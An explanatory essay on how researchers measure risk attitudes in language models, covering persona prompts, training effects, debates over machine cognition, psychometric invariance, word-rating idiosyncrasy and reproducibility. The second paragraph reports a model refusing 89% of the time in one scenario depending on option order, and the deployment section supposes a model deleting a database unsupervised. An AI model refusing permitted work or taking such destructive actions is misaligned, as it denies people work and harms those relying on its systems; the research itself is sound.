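Context affected older models more than their successors. Across 21 situations (thirteen scenarios and eight versions of the token game), it shifted the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 to 13 cases each, and those of their successors in at most one. Greater consistency is not always an improvement, since a good adviser might reasonably take more risk with tokens than with teachers' pensions. Some newer models did adjust to the person affected. Kimi K3 would settle for 1.8 tokens less when choosing for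 a human than for itself, and Opus 5 for 1.1 less, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about AI autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A study that presented the options in only one order would have missed this difference.

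### Playing a character, and changing the default

A persona prompt tests how well a model can play a character. A model that can play both bold and cautious characters may still have a default risk attitude of its own, just as an actor who plays a reckless gambler may be careful with money.

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, measured personality traits and risk-taking in an older set of models. They asked each model for the smallest sure amount it would accept instead of a gamble, such as a 90% chance of $100. Because the model gives an amount instead of choosing between options, the order and labels of options can't bias its answer. Without a persona, most models were close to risk-neutral.

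The team then told the models to answer as people with different levels of openness, the Big Five trait that covers curiosity and imagination. More open people tend to take more risks for gains. Prompts describing a more open person made GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet take more risks for gains (the correlations between openness and risk taking were 0.52 and 0.41), but made Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash take fewer (−0.33 and −0.51). Claude 3 Sonnet ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking, whereas even the most open version of GPT-4o did not become risk-seeking for gains. The prompts didn't mention risk, so the models had to infer how someone with that personality would treat it, and a prompt that directly asked for boldness might have worked better.

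How well a model's choices fit an assigned persona also depends on the task. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models made reasonable choices for a given persona in simple situations but did worse in more complex economic decisions. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers improved how the models handled losses.

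Personas may also change a model's self-reports more than its behavior. In the 11-model study, Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 character descriptions. These made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but did not bring the self-reports closer to how the models played the card game. A company that gives its model a cautious persona should therefore check the model's decisions as well as its self-description.

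Training can change a model's default risk attitude. Ouyang and colleagues tested 50 models and linked training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty to risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models may grow more cautious at high stakes because of this training. Another possible reason is that models imitate people, who also become more cautious as real stakes rise.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to push models toward risk neutrality instead, at least on lotteries with stated odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also tested versions of open models saved after successive stages of training, and found no systematic effect of the stage that uses human preferences. That stage only partly overlaps with the training that Ouyang and colleagues studied, so the two findings do not directly conflict. To separate the effects, researchers could train copies of the same base model in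 each way and give them identical lotteries at low and high stakes.

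## Whether language models have dispositions, and what a risk score can tell

Mata's own research on language models mostly uses them to study people. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected people's ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, such as vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, and tried to predict how risky people find each one. The traditional method uses people's answers to nine other questions, such as how much dread the risk evokes and how fatal its consequences are. Hussain and colleagues compared this method with one that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. A computer can learn embeddings from large amounts of text or from free associations, the words that come to mind when people see another word.

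For risks left out of the fitting, the nine questions explained 81.8% of the variation in average risk ratings. The best text embedding explained 71.9%, and combining it with an embedding from free associations raised this to 79.4%. The nine questions and the free associations together explained 91.0%, so the associations add information that isn't in the answers to the questions. Text embeddings are available for almost any word, so researchers can use them to estimate the perceived risk of things that nobody has rated.

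In the University of Basel's *Risk-taking from a psychological perspective*, Mata says that researchers have measured risk preference mainly with artificial computer games, and that text could be "a treasure trove of new data on risk behavior". *On the semantic representation of risk* (2022) links language to risk preference. People who associated risk with threat rated themselves as less willing to take risks than people who associated it with fortune, even after the analysis accounted for age and gender.

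Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, review other uses of language models. The models can find psychological questionnaires that measure the same thing under different names. They can help describe people's surroundings, for example by extracting the trade-offs from 100,000 real dilemmas posted online. They can also serve as models of human cognition. Centaur, a language model trained on data from many behavioral experiments, predicts what a participant will choose next. Wulff and Mata warn that good predictions do not guarantee an explanation. Salis and Lieto (2026) go further, arguing that human-level performance is no evidence that Centaur works the way a mind does.

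A model used as an instrument doesn't need to have a risk preference. If it accurately predicts people's ratings of nuclear energy, it works, whether or not it has any attitude to nuclear energy itself. When researchers treat a model as a respondent, they take its answers as evidence about the model, and a match with human data no longer validates those answers. For example, a model might predict perfectly how a cautious retiree would fill in a risk questionnaire and still invest that retiree's savings recklessly.

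### The argument against "just"

Some critics would say that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have an attitude at all. Mata's most direct statement on this is the 2025 rebuttal with Hussain and Wulff, which covers two forms of the dismissal. The more common one is "it's just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or part of a word). Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Developers train language models only to predict the next token.
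2. Predicting the next token is a simple objective.
3. A simple objective cannot produce anything as complex as cognition.

Hussain and colleagues mainly dispute the inference that a system trained on a simple objective must itself be simple. By the same reasoning, they write, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected for leaving offspring. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text and competition for resources may have favored cognition. But a model could also develop cognition by learning to predict text, because people wrote the text for reasons of their own, and a model that captures those reasons will predict it better.

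They also question whether a simple predictive objective sets models apart from people, since several prominent theories hold that the brain also works by predicting its input. This reply can persuade only someone who accepts such theories. They add that developers now also train models on human feedback and on rewards for correct answers, although prediction still used most of the data and computing power when they wrote.

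The second form of the dismissal is "it's just a machine". The strongest version holds that cognition is human by definition. Hussain and colleagues accept that this is logically valid but find it unhelpful, since biologists learned a great deal by extending concepts such as self-awareness to other animals. A milder version demands very strong evidence of machine cognition, because people readily see thought in simple programs. They answer that people are also prone to the opposite mistake of treating human thought as uniquely special. We can't determine how much evidence to require from these two opposite biases, so the useful part of their reply is their proposal to name the capacity in question, say what would count as having it, and apply the same standard to people and models.

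Hussain and colleagues do not claim that language models have cognition, let alone human-like cognition, and they do not define it. They exempt critics who document specific failures or who argue that manipulating symbols is different from grasping their meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion, arguing that cognition comes in degrees, so one failed task does not prove that a capacity is absent.

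Even a model with cognition might have no risk preference, because a risk preference is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way, and cognition is an ability. A model could reason well about every gamble and still adopt whatever attitude to risk the latest prompt suggested. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which criticizes both those who humanize the models and those who dismiss them, notes that current models lack a stable internal state that would support human-like understanding. They might still have dispositions, because a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same between conversations and could hold a lasting tendency.

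### Whether to give models human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving models tests designed for people and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot is dead.

Their technical argument concerns how a test links answers to a trait. In the usual model, the answer $X_i$ to item $i$ is

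$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ a baseline, $\varepsilon_i$ noise, and the loading $\lambda_i$ shows how strongly the trait moves the answer. Psychologists estimate these values from a sample of people. Suppose the loading of "I enjoy taking chances" is 0.8 in people but 0.1 in models. A two-point difference in the trait then changes a person's answer by 1.6 points and a model's by 0.2, so the same gap between two answers means something different in each group.

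A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $g$ is the group. Sühr and colleagues argue that without this property, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups, if both have it at all. They add that a "human-like" score is weak evidence. On a personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages in one sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66, and a model can also score in that range by repeating a single answer.

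Sühr and colleagues also warn of false certification, in which people trust a model more than they should because it scored well on a human test. Their example is three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The case illustrates misplaced trust, but Sühr and colleagues give no evidence that a test score caused it.

This position is compatible with the 2025 rebuttal. Researchers can credit models with dispositions without relying on human questionnaires, just as biologists credit crows with intelligence without using them. Holding people and models to the same standard even supports Sühr and colleagues, because psychologists also check for measurement invariance before they use a test in a new country or language. Wulff's work shows that one person can hold both views. Wulff co-wrote the rebuttal and, in a later paper with Valentin Kriegmair, cites Sühr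 and colleagues for the claim that the validity of human questionnaires does not carry over to language models. These publications don't make clear whether Mata agrees with that claim. The two groups still differ in emphasis, since Hussain and colleagues worry more about dismissing models too soon, while Sühr and colleagues are more concerned about crediting them too soon.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses human questionnaires, which nine models answered five times each in Chinese and English, but treats the scores as response profiles rather than human traits. This reading is safer, although a profile can be reproducible simply because the model has a stable response bias, of the kind Meyer and colleagues found.

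### Judging 100,000 words

A test designed for models could drop the questionnaire altogether. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate up to 107,083 words on 14 scales, for instance how exciting, how masculine or feminine, or how closely related to morality each word is. Each model rated each word five times, with some randomness switched on, which produced about 74.9 million ratings. They then divided each rating into parts:

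$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on attempt $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The consensus $\tau_i$ is how far the models on average rate word $i$ above or below $\mu$. The bias $\beta_j$ is how far model $j$ tends to rate all words above or below $\mu$. The idiosyncrasy $\iota_{ij}$ is the part of model $j$'s typical rating of word $i$ that the overall average, consensus and bias don't explain, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is random variation between attempts.

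Suppose the average rating on a 7-point scale is 4, the models on average rate "wolf" one point higher, and model A rates everything half a point higher than the average model does. Model A should then give "wolf" 5.5. If its five ratings of the word average 6.5, it has an idiosyncrasy of +1 for that word. Repeated ratings are essential because a single 6.5 could be due to chance.

Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for gender association. Consensus accounted for 32.1%, and bias and random variation accounted for the rest. In simulated data without idiosyncrasy, the same analysis gave an estimate of less than 0.033% for idiosyncrasy's share.

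Kriegmair and Wulff then tested whether a model's idiosyncrasies form a pattern. They predicted its deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, and compared this with predictions from other models' deviations. The model's own deviations predicted 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variation. This is also some evidence against the objection that a seemingly idiosyncratic model may simply favor extreme ratings. Such a model would appear idiosyncratic in the equation, because $\beta_j$ only captures a constant shift. But its ratings would exaggerate the consensus, so other models' deviations should predict its deviations about equally well.

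This is good evidence that models differ in more than how they use a scale, but it is not yet evidence about risk. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist when words appear in context and whether they predict any other behavior. The method would also have to change before anyone used it for risk preference. A model that is more cautious than the others in every situation differs from them by a constant, which would appear as bias in the equation. Researchers would have to combine the large set of situations with the balanced design that Meyer and colleagues recommend.

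### What counts as one individual

All of these methods compare individuals, but it isn't obvious what counts as an individual among language models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pretrained ones. Related models may respond alike, so counting each as a separate respondent could make the sample seem larger and more varied than it is.

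A single model can also play many characters. If a researcher gives one model 30 persona prompts and counts the results as 30 respondents, the differences between them mostly reflect the prompts. Meyer and colleagues avoided this by testing only the default state, which they consider most relevant to actual use, but they call the question open.

The sensible unit of analysis depends on the claim. A claim that a training method makes models cautious is about the weights, so the caution should appear under many different prompts. Someone who wants to deploy a model needs to know about the configured system, which is one version of the model with its system prompt (the deploying company's standing instructions), tools and permissions. Adding a term for the persona to Kriegmair and Wulff's equation could show how much the model and the persona each matter. If risk choices varied greatly between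 personas and hardly at all between models, it would make little sense to call any one model risk-averse.

### A deployment decision

Suppose a developer gives a model 20 risk items, all worded so that a higher rating means more willingness to take risks, and its answers average 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The developer reports that the model is risk-averse and wants to let it manage clients' savings or maintain a company's software overnight, unsupervised.

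The score shows only that this version of the model gives low numbers to these items with this prompt. To find out whether that reflects caution, the developer could add 20 reverse-keyed items. If the model averages 3.9 on those, the formulas of Meyer and colleagues give a trait estimate of 2.1 and no bias, so the score still indicates caution. If it averages 2.3, the trait estimate is 2.9, which is almost neutral, and the bias is −0.8, so the low score reflects a tendency to choose low numbers rather than caution.

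Even the better result would only describe how the model rates itself, and stated intentions have so far been a poor guide to how models play risky games. Risk aversion in the economist's sense could also be the wrong kind of caution for the job. A manager that avoids variance might keep a 30-year-old's pension in cash for decades, which would probably be bad for the client. In software, the danger is harm, and the odds are rarely stated. A model may turn down every unfavorable gamble and still delete a database because it fails to detect that there is no backup.

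The developer therefore needs to test the configured system on the work itself. The savings test should use realistic portfolios and the real sums, since several recent models grow more cautious as the stakes rise. It should also vary the order of the options and include clients who urge the model to be bolder. The software test should use a copy of the company's systems in which the model can do no real damage, and include some tasks where the quickest solution is dangerous. Separate danger ratings, like those that Sun and colleagues asked for, would help explain any bad decisions.

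A risk score is an average, but the safety of an unattended system depends on rare events, which take many trials to detect. If a system completes $n$ independent test runs without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). After 300 clean runs, that is 1%, so a system that does 1,000 similar jobs a night could still average up to ten disasters a night. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the estimate holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. Until such testing is done, it would be reasonable to cap the sums the model can move and to require a person's approval for anything irreversible.

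### Repeating the tests

Such results are only useful if other people can check them and repeat them after the system changes. *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science* (Hussain, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which Mata co-wrote, argues that behavioral science needs open models for transparency, reproducibility and data protection. A researcher who downloads a model can keep that exact version and need not send participants' data to a company. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) also urges psychologists to prioritize open models. Wulff and Mata add that open-weight models often come with little information about their training. Researchers can repeat a risk test on such a model but may be unable to find out why its answers are cautious.

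Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain the problems with closed models in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Companies update these models, sometimes without notice, and eventually retire them, after which nobody can replicate the earlier findings. Commercial products also surround the model with hidden instructions, filters and other components, so an outsider can't tell which of them made a decision cautious. Fully closed products return only text, not the probabilities of the possible answers, which Meyer and colleagues needed for six of their risk tests.

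If the developer in the example owns the weights, it can keep a copy of the version it tested. A client or regulator with access only to the product cannot keep a copy, and could learn little about a closed model from results on a different, open one. But a single run in which the product wipes a database is enough to show that this can happen, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs. A record of 30,000 clean runs applies only to the version that produced it.
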